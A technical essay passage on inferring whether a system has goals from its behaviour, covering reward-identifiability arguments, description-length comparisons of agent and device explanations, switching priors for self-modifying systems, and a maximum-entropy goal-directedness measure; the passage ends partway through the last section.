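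The most important result for testing in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) is that every system can be interpreted as having goals and beliefs in at least one way. For any deterministic system, meaning one that never acts at random, the paper describes an environment where success remains possible only while the system does exactly what it would do anyway. A rock, for example, acts optimally in an environment where any movement causes failure. The paper proves that the deterministic systems are exactly those that are the only optimal policy for some teleo-environment (an environment with a criterion for success). It therefore questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle.

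That conclusion is right about whether any goal fits a system, because one always does, but it leaves open which goals predict the system's behaviour well with little effort. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank attributions this way, and they doubt that the attribution for the rock would ever be useful.

### Why behaviour does not single out a goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, reach a similar conclusion even for an observer who prefers simple explanations. Their argument has five steps:

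1. At best, an observer knows a system's whole policy π.
2. The policy results from a goal and a way of pursuing it. They call the goal a reward function R and the way of pursuing it a planner p, so that p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the system's biases and mistakes.
3. Every possible R fits, because there is always a planner that ignores R and simply follows π. The policy alone therefore rules out no goal.
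4. Choosing the pair with the shortest description does not help. Any pair that fits contains enough information to write down π, and it takes very little more to add "ignore the goal" or "the goal is to do whatever π does". These empty pairs are therefore among the shortest.
5. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and adds almost nothing to the description.

The fifth step gives two descriptions of the forty agents that predict exactly the same behaviour:

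- Their goal is to be as close as possible to 100 idle units, and they always choose the best action for it.
- Their goal is to be as far as possible from 100 idle units, and they always choose the worst action for it.

Even the constant utility function from the first section, which predicts nothing when the planner is rational, fits the behaviour perfectly when paired with a planner that just follows π, but only because that planner determines the predictions by itself.

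Armstrong and Mindermann prove the fourth and fifth steps for any programming language in which these manipulations are short. They also claim that the sensible description of a person is much longer than the empty ones, but can argue for this only informally because nobody has formally defined "sensible".

One reply is to restrict what counts as an explanation. An observer can list the candidate goals beforehand and allow only goals about outcomes, which excludes "do whatever π does". The observer can also assume that the system is reasonably competent, which excludes the reversed pair. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They think people must already share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

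Another reply is to require predictions in new situations. This rules out a goal that someone has fitted to past choices, because such a goal makes no predictions about choices outside the record, but it does not rule out the reversed pair, which makes the same predictions as the original in every situation.

Which description is correct hardly matters to an observer who only wants to predict the system, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help or improve it. If the operator gave the forty agents a better planner, they would hold 100 units more precisely under the first description and move away from 100 under the second. A self-reorganising system might also improve its own planner. But to use such a change to tell the descriptions apart, the observer would have to know that only the planner had changed, which behaviour alone cannot show.

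### Whether outward behaviour can establish agency

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency*, argue that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular, because behaviour then becomes the definition of agency. Behaviour can also mislead, since the best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may perform equally well through very different mechanisms.

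They propose a necessary condition based on how a system processes information. Class I systems respond directly to each input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory, but transform their inputs by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the transformation itself changes in response to what the system has done:

$$R_t=\mathcal{T}_t[I_t]+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1}=\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t,R_t)$$

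I is the input, R the response, 𝒯 the transformation, 𝒢 the rule that updates it, and ε random error. Kagan and colleagues consider Class III necessary but not sufficient for agency. The forty agents would probably qualify as Class III because they rewrite their routing rules, but a simulated electronic component in the paper that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity also qualifies.

An instrumentalist, who treats goals as tools for prediction, could reply that "behaviour" should include what a system would do in other circumstances. The poker player's skill would show up over many hands, and the transducers of McGregor and colleagues already cover inputs nobody has tried. Kagan and colleagues also demonstrate their own classes with records of inputs and outputs. They feed an oscillating signal into each simulated system, and the adaptive component stands out because its response drifts over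 time. When different mechanisms produce the same behaviour, Dennett argues that it can be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest pattern.

The classes are also not clear-cut. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats under Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which are the same thing, under Class II. If an observer counts 𝒯 as part of the system's memory, a Class III system becomes a Class II system with the fixed rule 𝒢. Kagan and colleagues reject the idea that agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, which a later section discusses, but their own condition seems to depend on that frame. Their objection is strongest against short records, because an observer who has seen only a few situations may well mistake a fixed routine for a goal. Knowing the mechanism would help the observer choose which other situations to try.

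### A prediction about the forty agents

Under the reactive rule from the first section, each agent stops a copy whenever its jobs run late. To tell whether the agents follow this rule or pursue a goal, the observer can wait until 100 units are idle and then send 30 tiny jobs with deadlines no machine could meet.

If the agents aim to keep 100 units idle and know that 100 are idle, they have no reason to stop any copies. The goal hypothesis therefore predicts that idle capacity will stay near 100. Under the reactive rule, the late jobs will make agents stop up to 30 copies, so idle capacity could rise to about 130 if each copy uses one unit. The observer can run this experiment from outside, and neither prediction depends on the current routing rules.

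The observer should write down the agents' supposed beliefs before sending the jobs. Otherwise, if idle capacity rises to 130, someone could defend the proposed goal by claiming that the agents wrongly believed capacity was about to run out. Dennett accepts that observers can refute an interpretation by forcing its defenders to invent ever stranger beliefs.

If idle capacity stays at 100, that counts against this particular rule, but explanations other than the goal remain. Late jobs would not affect a scheduler's limit, and selection among copies would have nothing to act on while capacity was plentiful. A different fixed rule, "stop a copy whenever fewer than 100 units are idle", also makes the same prediction as the goal, without assuming any beliefs.

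## Comparing the shortest agent and device descriptions

A goal and a fixed rule can lead to the same prediction, as "keep 100 units idle" and "stop a copy whenever fewer than 100 units are idle" do for the forty agents. An observer can then ask which gives the shorter description of everything the system has done. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns that comparison into a calculation. It describes a system once as a device, by its input-output rule, and once as an agent, by a goal that the system mostly acts to achieve. It then uses Bayes' rule to give each description a probability.

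### Two mixtures and Bayes' rule

The observer does not know which rule or goal to test, so Orseau and colleagues average over many of each. If x is the record of inputs and y the record of outputs, the two averages are

$$M_d(y|x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y|x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad M_g(y|x)=\sum_u w_u\,\pi_u(y|x)$$

Here d(y|x) is the probability of the outputs if the system is device d, and π_u(y|x) is their probability if the system pursues the utility function u. The weights w add up to 1 within each average and express how plausible each candidate was before the observer saw anything. "Agent" and "device" both start with a probability of ½, which cancels out of Bayes' rule:

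$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y|x)}{M_g(y|x)+M_d(y|x)}$$

"Device" gets the remaining probability, so the two always add up to 1, even when neither description is any good.

Orseau and colleagues report −ln M for each average, in nats. This is the measure of surprise from the first section, and it is also a description length. To keep messages short, a code should give its few short codewords to the likely records. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the natural code for a hypothesis uses −log₂ P bits for a record with probability P, up to rounding. A record with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. If the agent description is one nat shorter than the device description, the record is about 2.7 times as probable under the agent description.

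The average is also closely related to the single shortest description. For any goal u on the list,

$$-\ln M_g\;\le\;-\ln w_u-\ln\pi_u(y|x)$$

The right-hand side is the length needed to describe the goal plus the length needed to encode the outputs given that goal. The length under the average is never greater than the smallest such total, and it is only slightly less if one goal fits much better than the others.

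### Counting best and non-best moves

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They listed four goals, one for each balloon. The calculation for the agent side has four steps:

1. For each goal, solve the decision problem. Reaching the balloon earns a reward of 1, later rewards count for less, and the best moves from any cell are those with the highest value.
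2. Follow the triangle's path of T moves and count how many were best moves (T⁺).
3. Suppose that the triangle makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε, and average over all values of ε from 0 to 1.
4. Average over the four goals, with a weight of ¼ each.

The third step has an exact solution. If b moves tie for best at a given step, then

$$\pi_u(y|x)=\Bigg(\prod_{\text{best moves}}\frac{1}{b}\Bigg)\Bigg(\prod_{\text{other moves}}\frac{1}{4-b}\Bigg)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

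where the last bracket is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ of the T moves were best. For example, suppose that a triangle makes ten moves, nine of them best, and that there are never any ties. Its path has a probability of 1/3 × 1/(11 × 10) = 1/330, which costs 5.8 nats. Naming one of four goals adds at most 1.4. Listing the ten moves without any hypothesis would cost 10 × ln 4 = 13.9 nats.

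Letting ε go up to 1 includes systems that nearly always avoid the best move. With only two possible moves, a mouse that always walks away from the cheese then scores as well on the goal of reaching it as one that always walks towards it. An observer can prevent this by keeping ε below ½. The problem is much smaller with four possible moves, because a non-best move could be any of three.

On the device side, the triangle reacts to just two things: its last move and what is in the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or one of the four balloons). That makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible fixed rules. Orseau and colleagues also allow for random deviations from a rule. If the triangle has been in situation c a total of T_c times and made move i on T_{c,i} of them, then

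$$M_d(y|x)=\prod_c\frac{3!\,\prod_i T_{c,i}!}{(T_c+3)!}$$

This is the same as predicting each move with a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4), where n is the number of earlier visits to the situation and k is the number of times the triangle made that move there. The first move in a new situation has a probability of ¼. If the triangle makes the same move on every visit, the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. A triangle that goes six times round a loop of four moves meets four situations six times each. The six moves in each situation have a combined probability of 1/84, so describing all 24 moves takes 17.7 nats, compared with 33.3 for listing them.

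The observer needs a clearly identified system, a complete step-by-step record of its inputs and outputs, a list of candidate goals, and a model of the environment good enough to show which moves are best. In the general version, the agent can be uncertain about its environment and learn as it goes, but the observer still has to specify the agent's initial beliefs.

An outside observer of the forty agents could use rejected and interrupted jobs as outputs. But the observer could not tell which response was best without seeing copies stop or knowing how much capacity each response frees.

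### Five paths through the grid

Orseau and colleagues compared the two descriptions for these paths, among others:

| Path | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, by 19.47 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, by 6.85 |
| Poor route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, by 11.49 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, by 25.46 |
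| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, by 2.47 |

With equal priors, the probability of "agent" depends only on the difference between the two description lengths. For the straight path, the difference is 6.85 nats, so the path is e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent description. The probability of "agent" is therefore 944/945, or 0.999.

The poor route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, yet it provides more nats of evidence for "agent" than the straight path does. Each step adds a little evidence, and the poor route has many steps. An observer can therefore use the result to judge how confident to be that a goal helps to explain the path, but not how strongly or how well the system pursues the goal.

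The random path also shows why the observer should look at the description lengths themselves. Listing its 100 moves at ln 4 nats each takes 138.6 nats, which is shorter than either description. Bayes' rule still gives "device" a probability of 0.92, because the only alternative is "agent". If the observer added "random moves" as a third option and gave all three the same prior, that option would get a probability of about 0.95. The agent description of the circling path is also useless, since it takes 37.48 nats and listing the path's 25 moves would take 34.7.

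The wall-turning result depends partly on the list of goals, which contained only balloons. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that someone might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but adding that goal would probably not have changed the result. In an open space, several moves avoid the walls equally well, so at most steps the goal would not predict which one the triangle makes, whereas the rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" predicts the exact move.

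Leaving out the right goal is generally much worse than including too many wrong ones. Adding 100 irrelevant goals to a list of four reduces the weight of the right one from 1/4 to 1/104, which makes the agent description only 3.3 nats longer. Deciding how specific each goal should be is harder. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how an observer could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin.

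These paths demonstrate the method but don't test its accuracy, because the experimenters could make the triangle follow whatever moves they chose, and there was no independent fact about its goals to check the results against. Xu and Rivera (2024) point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

### A stone, a thermostat and a Go network

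Three informal examples in *Agents and Devices* show when each description is shorter. One is a falling stone, which follows a parabola. Newton's laws give this path directly, whereas describing the stone as an agent that wants to reach the ground would still require explaining why it takes that path. The device description is therefore shorter.

A thermostat is a borderline case because its device description, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", is about as long as its agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. An observer can say that it has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, but this description is no shorter than the rule.

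Unlike the stone, the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a shorter description as an agent than as a device. "It wants to win at Go" is very short, whereas a description of the network's mechanism would consist mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The network can play well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead, so even a purely reactive system can have a shorter description as an agent.

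A goal therefore shortens a description most when it replaces many separate rules. Bennett makes a similar point in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* about an animal that looks for food in many ways, each in response to different sensory inputs. These behaviours share the goal of finding food, which distinguishes them from the rest of what the animal does, but Bennett doubts that physiology would reveal any such common feature.

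The forty agents look like the thermostat if their only response to a capacity shortage is to stop copies. If they also turned jobs away, moved work to quieter hours and merged duplicate tasks, each when it was the best way to restore the 100 units, a device description would need a rule for every case.

### The choice of devices, prior and computing time

The comparison also depends on which devices the observer allows. The triangle's devices could not react to its position, although the agent description used its position to work out the best moves. If the observer let the devices use position too, every cell on a single straight path would be a new situation, so the device description would be no shorter than a list of the moves. But if the triangle took the same route a hundred times, such a device would learn the route almost perfectly. If someone then moved the balloon, the device would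 have to learn a new route, while the agent description would only need a new calculation of the best moves.

Xu and Rivera use a much simpler alternative to "agent", in which every possible policy is equally likely. Their randomly generated test problems have ten states and four actions, which gives about a million fixed policies. Each takes 13.9 nats to describe, whether it is a simple habit or a complicated one. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from random policies. The most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left the system where it was. A system running in circles also keeps moving, so it would look goal-directed on that clue alone, although Orseau and colleagues' devices describe it very well.

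At the other extreme, the observer could allow every device that a computer program can describe and give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. This is known as Solomonoff's prior. Orseau and colleagues consider it the best choice in principle, because it can learn any computable pattern, but it limits how far ahead the agent description can get. The reason is an inequality that *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives for any computable model P of a record y:

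$$K(y)\;\le\;-\log_2 P(y)+K(P)+\text{constant}$$

The length of a description is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces what it describes. An agent description includes the agent's goals, its model of the environment and its method for finding the best moves. A program that computes all of this and uses it to predict the outputs is itself a device. The shortest device description can therefore be longer than the shortest agent description by at most the length of that program, which Orseau and colleagues call an interpreter.

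If the interpreter takes 500 bits, the agent description can never be more than 500 bits shorter than the device description, however long the observer watches. In a programming language with a built-in planning command, the interpreter might take only 20 bits, which would reduce the maximum difference to 20 bits. Grünwald notes that switching between general-purpose languages changes the length of any description by no more than a constant. That constant hardly matters for a long description, but here it can be as large as the difference the observer is trying to measure.

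Solomonoff's prior works badly for the Go network because it ignores running time. A program that searches every possible continuation of a game of Go counts as a device and is only a few lines long, though it would take far too long to run. The agent description's huge advantage over the device description would therefore shrink to a few lines of code.

A speed prior takes running time into account. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) analyses one that gives a program p a weight of 2^−|p|/t, where |p| is its length in bits and t its running time. Doubling the running time therefore lowers the weight as much as adding one bit to the program. A device that tries every sequence of ten moves in the grid has to check about a million sequences, which is equivalent to adding 20 bits, and looking 20 moves ahead is equivalent to adding 40. The agent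 description's advantage is no longer limited to the length of the interpreter, because the time a device spends planning when it imitates an agent also lowers its weight.

Orseau and colleagues point out that if the list of goals is broad enough to describe any device as an agent, everything may start to look like an agent, because planning adds nothing to the length of an agent description. They suggest penalising longer goals more heavily, for example by changing a goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. A goal that takes 50 bits to describe would then get the weight that a 100-bit goal had before. This correction is fairly arbitrary, so an observer who used it should check whether a slightly different penalty would change the result.

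Neither prior is practical for real systems. No program can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. Filan and colleagues prove that theirs is computable, but its running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the record. The observer therefore has to choose a limited set of devices and should report which ones. A probability of 0.999 for "agent" only means that the listed goals did much better than those devices.

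### Too few behaviours and the rock in the pipe

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. One is that a system with very few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. If it makes a single choice between left and right, every description of that choice is already very short. Indeed, with one candidate goal, the formulas give a probability of ½ on both sides of the comparison.

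Watching the system for longer in the same situation does not help distinguish an agent from a device. If it chooses the better option 100 times, both descriptions give the record a probability of 1/101, because a fixed habit would produce the same choices. The record takes 4.6 nats to encode under either description, so the probability of "agent" is still ½.

Varied situations do help distinguish an agent from a device. Suppose the system makes ten choices in each of ten situations and always picks the better option. The agent description is still 4.6 nats long, but the device description needs ten separately learned rules, which make it 24.0 nats long. If the device could instead respond to a single cue, such as which side the cheese is on, it would need only two rules. With 50 choices for each side, its description would be 7.9 nats long, and the odds in favour of "agent" would fall to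 about 26 to 1.

Their other objection is that the method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so an accidental fit may be mistaken for a goal. Their example is the rock that blocks a pipe. Suppose an observer treats the rock's size as its output, with ten possible sizes, and lists "block the flow" as the only goal. For one pipe, the agent description gives the size that blocks it a probability of ½ and the device description gives it 1/10, so the probability of "agent" is 0.83. Recording the same rock in the same pipe ten times makes the mistake worse, raising the odds to about 8,400 to 1 in favour of "agent".

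Part of this comes from a poor choice of devices. The formula treats all ten sizes as possible every time, although rocks do not change size. Devices that always give the same output would describe all ten observations in 2.3 nats, slightly less than the agent description's 2.4.

Testing the rock in different pipes solves the problem, even with the original devices. If the observer tries the rock in ten pipes that each need a different size, it fits only one of them. The device description is then much shorter, at 11.4 nats against 24.5 for the agent description. But anyone who gives this answer largely concedes the objection, because the observer had to find out what the rock does when the pipe changes. That is the kind of evidence Kenton and colleagues ask for, and a record never covers every possible change.

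The disagreement is sharpest over the Go network. Orseau and colleagues use it as a clear case for the agent description. Kenton and colleagues would generally treat a trained policy as they treat the thermostat, counting it as an agent only together with its training process. If someone changed the game so that every stone landed one point to the left of where the network placed it, the network might carry on as before. An observer who assumed that it wants to win at Go would then predict its moves badly, unless the observer had also assumed that the network would go on believing its stones land where it puts them.

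## Description lengths when the policy rewrites itself

A trained Go network keeps the same weights from one game to the next, so one device or one goal can describe its whole record. The forty agents rewrite one another's routing rules, so a description that fits them now may fail later. The comparison between the agent and device descriptions then depends heavily on which one the observer allows to change.

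### A self-editing program is one fixed function

A program that rewrites its own code is still a device. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model self-modification by giving each action two parts: something the program does in the world, and the policy it will use at the next step. The starting policy determines the first action and the second policy. The second policy and the first input determine the second action and the third policy, and so on. The starting policy and the inputs therefore determine what the program does at every later step. However often it edits itself, it is one function from its whole history to its next output. If the program uses random numbers, the function gives probabilities for that output. If someone else patches the code, the patch has to count as an input.

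Orseau and colleagues define devices as functions of the full history, so in principle their device class contains every such program. But the devices they used for the triangle react only to its last move and the cell in front of it, and pool their counts over the whole record, so they cannot represent a rule that changes halfway.

The agent from the first section sends 50 jobs left and then 50 jobs right. A device that learns how often the agent chooses each side needs 3.9 nats for the first 50 jobs and 67.5 for the next 50, because it starts the second half with a very high probability for "left". The total is 71.4 nats, more than the 69.3 needed to list the jobs one by one.

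Behaviour alone does not show how often a system has rewritten itself. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that an observer can describe any agent as switching among simpler ones, in infinitely many ways. The record of 100 jobs fits both an agent that switches once between two habits and an agent with a single policy that counts to 50.

### How the switching prior works

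To describe a system whose goal changes, Orseau and colleagues borrow a technique from Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *Context Tree Switching*. It averages over every possible sequence of policies, without having to list the sequences:

1. Give each of the N candidate policies a weight of 1/N.
2. Predict the next move with the weighted average of the policies' predictions.
3. Update the weights by Bayes' rule once the move is known.
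4. Keep a share t/(t + 1) of each updated weight, and divide the remaining 1/(t + 1) equally among all N policies.

In symbols, if π(y_t) is the probability that policy π gave to the move at step t, its next weight is

$$w_{\pi,t+1}=\frac{t}{t+1}\cdot\frac{w_{\pi,t}\,\pi(y_t)}{\sum_{\pi'}w_{\pi',t}\,\pi'(y_t)}+\frac{1}{t+1}\cdot\frac{1}{N}$$

Under the last term, the system picks its goal afresh after step t with probability 1/(t + 1). A policy that has predicted badly for a long time still keeps a weight of at least 1/(N(t + 1)), so switching to it adds at most ln(t + 1) + ln N nats to the description length. Staying with the same goal adds at most ln((t + 1)/t) nats at step t, which totals only 6.9 nats over the first 1,000 steps.

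With four goals, a switch at step 1,000 adds ln 1,001 + ln 4 = 8.3 nats to the agent description. If that description otherwise saves 0.1 nats a step over the device description, the new goal must last about 83 steps to offset the addition. At step 100,000, the switch would add 12.9 nats, and the new goal would have to last about 129 steps.

A chance of switching that falls over time suits a system that settles down. For a system that never stops reorganising, the observer can use a constant chance instead. *Hierarchical Partitioning Forecaster* (2023) splits the description length of a switching sequence into terms for the first choice, each switch and each step without a switch. With a constant chance of 1/50, encoding the timing of a switch takes 3.9 nats, and every other step takes 0.02. If a system changes every 50 steps over 10,000 steps, encoding the timing of all the changes takes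 about 980 nats, compared with about 1,650 under the falling chance. However, the observer has to know roughly how often the system changes.

### A path with two targets

Orseau and colleagues tried the switching prior on one path, in which the triangle heads for a balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to the green balloon instead.

| Description | Length (nats) |
|---|---|
| Device | 64.49 |
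| Agent with one fixed goal | 92.14 |
| Agent that can switch goals | 30.30 |

The path favours the device description by about 28 nats if the goal is fixed, but the agent description by about 34 nats if the goal can switch. The weights clearly favoured the green balloon only after the triangle had entered the middle corridor.

However, Orseau and colleagues let only the agent description switch, which can mislead the observer in the example of the 100 jobs. Suppose the observer lists two goals, "keep the left machine busy" and "keep the right machine busy", and assumes that the agent always makes the best move. With the switching prior, the agent description takes 7.5 nats, almost 64 fewer than the 71.4-nat device description, even though the agent may simply have replaced one fixed rule with another. If the observer also lets the device description switch, between "always left" and "always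 right", it takes 7.5 nats too, and the probability of "agent" falls to ½.

### Letting devices change too

Veness and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of N models, allowing for m switches between models in n steps adds at most (m + 1)(ln N + ln n) nats to the description length under the best sequence with that many switches. This bound applies to switches between devices as well as switches between agents with different goals.

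Devices that learn also need to be restarted after each change. In *Freezing and Sleeping* (Koolen and van Erven, 2010), a predictor learns the frequency of ones in a block of ones, then a block of zeros, then more ones. If it learns from everything, it does very badly on the second block and poorly on the third. If it learns only from the blocks it has to predict, it does well on both kinds. For the 100 jobs, restarting the device at the halfway point cuts the description length from 71.4 nats to 7.9, plus the nats needed to encode where the restart occurs. If the agent later went back to sending jobs left, a device that had kept its counts from the first block would need 0.7 nats to encode 50 more.

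An observer who does not know where the restarts belong can average over many ways of cutting the record into segments, as *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) does. The technique works with any method of assigning probabilities to the data.

We can only guess how this would have affected the path with two targets. The straight path in the previous section took 18.16 nats to describe as a device, so two similar stretches might take 36. Specifying where the restart occurs would add about 7 nats if the path had 50 moves and the change came at move 20. The agent description would then still be shorter, but by about 13 nats instead of 34.

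Even in a fair comparison, one new goal can replace many separate rules. Suppose the triangle changes its goal and then visits ten situations 20 times each, always making the single best move. Both descriptions have to encode when the change happened. After that, a restarted device has to relearn its response in each situation, which takes 7.5 nats per situation, or 75 in total, while the goal description needs only 1.4 nats to name one of four goals.

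### Changes of policy, goal or rule

A self-reorganising system may keep the same goal while its policies change, it may change its goal, or its rules may change without any goal. To tell these apart, the observer can track the number of nats per step under three descriptions:

| What changes | One fixed goal | Switching goals | Restarting devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, with the same goal | Low throughout, perhaps with brief rises after rewrites | Much the same | Jumps at each rewrite, then falls |
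| Goal | Rises at the change and stays high | Jumps once, then falls | Jumps further, then falls |
| Rules, with no goal | High | High, or low only after repeated switches | Jumps at each rewrite, then falls |

If the forty agents are holding 100 units idle on purpose, for example, that goal should keep predicting how they respond to shortages through every rewrite of the routing rules. If its predictions fail after a rewrite, the goal looks more like a summary of the old rules.

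The table works only if the observer fixes the list of goals in advance. Otherwise, the observer could redescribe every change of policy as a change of goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent that foresees the effects of rewriting itself, and judges those effects by its present goal, has no reason to adopt a different goal. If a system's goal does keep changing, then either it does not plan this way or something else is changing the goal.

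Research on inferring goals from learners covers agents whose policy changes while their goal stays the same. Two earlier methods require the observer to have inside knowledge of the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses the learner's successive policy parameters, which an outsider cannot see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses the learner's behaviour instead, but assumes that the observer knows the learning rate.

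Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, make the weaker assumption that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best action by guessing that the goal is whatever the learner did last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the learner values the alternatives. The same guess would predict a habit perfectly, so the method helps an observer who already knows that there is a goal but gives no evidence that one exists.

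*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) handles changing goals by using a small neural network to predict from past events which goal is active. Ten thirsty mice had explored a dark maze of 127 positions for seven hours, and the model split their movements into seeking water, going home and exploring. On data it had not seen, its log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for an earlier goal-switching method. If these are averages per step, as their size suggests, the difference comes to 40 nats over 500 steps. But the model was compared only with other models that assume goals. The "exploring" mode also had no dominant target, so it may partly consist of movements that the other two goals did not explain.

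Their simulated test shows how a description can encode switches in fewer nats. An agent gives up its goal with a probability that rises by 15 percentage points each time it hits a barrier, up to 90 per cent. After four hits, a description that includes this rule gives the switch a probability of 60 per cent, so encoding the switch takes 0.5 nats. At that point, the observer could equally say that the agent has a single policy with a rule for giving up.

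The number of times a goal changes can also depend on what the observer sees. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) follows a simulated snake that chases a reward, which moves to a random place whenever the snake reaches it. The method treats the record as having 48 changes of reward over 2,022 actions, and it predicts 94 per cent of those actions. An observer who could see the reward would need no changes, because "go to the reward" covers the whole record. A method that looks for the fewest changes, like the one in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), does not remove this dependence. It may also select one very complicated goal over two simple ones, which minimising description length would not do.

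### Finding when the system changed

Methods for detecting changes can suggest where to look for a new policy or goal. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, use only an agent's inputs and outputs. They ask each agent the same questions at two times, measure how far its answers have moved, and shuffle the answers between the two times to estimate how much they would move by chance. They tried this on 99 language-model agents, each with access to the tweets of one member of the US Congress. Answers about public health shifted most around the start of COVID-19, while answers about sweets showed no such pattern. In simulations, the test flagged 5 to 10 per cent of unchanged agents, compared with the intended 5 per cent.

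An observer of the forty agents could send them the same test jobs every day and apply this method to the results. It would show that something had changed, but not whether the change served a purpose. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a change in one agent's policy can alter what the others observe, so one rewrite could also register several times.

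The number of changes an observer finds depends partly on the penalty they choose for adding another change point. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), the count fell from 22 to 12 to 5 as this penalty rose. The bits needed to encode a switch are a penalty of the same kind, so a result that holds at only one switching rate is weak.

### When the set of actions changes

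If the forty agents start a new copy, they can send jobs to it, which they could not do before. Any policy defined on the old set of actions gives this new action a probability of zero, so if the agents take it even once, that policy's description of their behaviour becomes infinitely long.

Adding every possible action from the start creates a subtler problem. Suppose the triangle could make eight moves instead of four but never used the extra ones. A device description would then need 13.7 nats instead of 7.5 to encode relearning one response over 20 visits, because the formula spreads its initial probability over eight moves. An agent description in which the triangle always makes the only best move would stay the same length. The odds would shift towards "agent" although the behaviour was identical. The observer can check for this by repeating the calculation with only the actions the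 system has used.

New goals and rules may also join the list of candidates partway through. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes a way to include them so that they neither gain nor lose weight for the steps they missed. The calculation treats each new candidate as if it had made the same prediction as the overall average at each of those steps.

### Evidence from systems that rewrite themselves

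No published study appears to have compared agent and device descriptions of a system that rewrites itself. The closest experiment, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), tests whether the rewriting responds to a particular failure. It analyses public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents have their code revised after a failed task, in most runs by an agent from the same lineage. The machine picks the failed task at random, so the agent's other failed tasks show how often a task is repaired by chance.

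In 12 of 145 revisions, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the revision, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3 per cent for those tasks and 11.6 per cent for the agents' other failures. The test had an estimated 89 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 8 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely, but it could have missed a small one. It would also have missed an edit that helped with every failure equally, because it measures only the difference between the two rates. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, feedback about the right failure did raise the repair rate by 20 percentage points.

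The study relied on internal logs and a benchmark that somebody had chosen, but an outside observer could use the same design. The observer could expose the forty agents to one randomly chosen kind of shortage, wait for signs of a rewrite, and then test them on several kinds. If, over many repetitions, they improved most on the kind they had just faced, the rewriting would be responding to what had gone wrong.

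## Measuring how well a goal predicts choices

An agent description can beat a device description simply because the observer chose a poor set of devices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, avoids that choice by comparing a supposed goal with random guessing. The calculation has four steps:

1. Suppose a utility function, and work out the range of average scores that policies can achieve on it, from the worst to the best.
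2. For every score in that range, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Among these policies, pick the one that best predicts what the system does.
4. Subtract the score of random guessing.

The second step keeps assumptions to a minimum, because the model policy is no more orderly than its level of success requires. Covering the whole range means that a clumsy system can still count as goal-directed. In symbols,

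$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\ln\pi'(D\mid o_D)-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Before each decision, the system observes o_D, then chooses from n_D options. Π_U is the set of policies from the second step.

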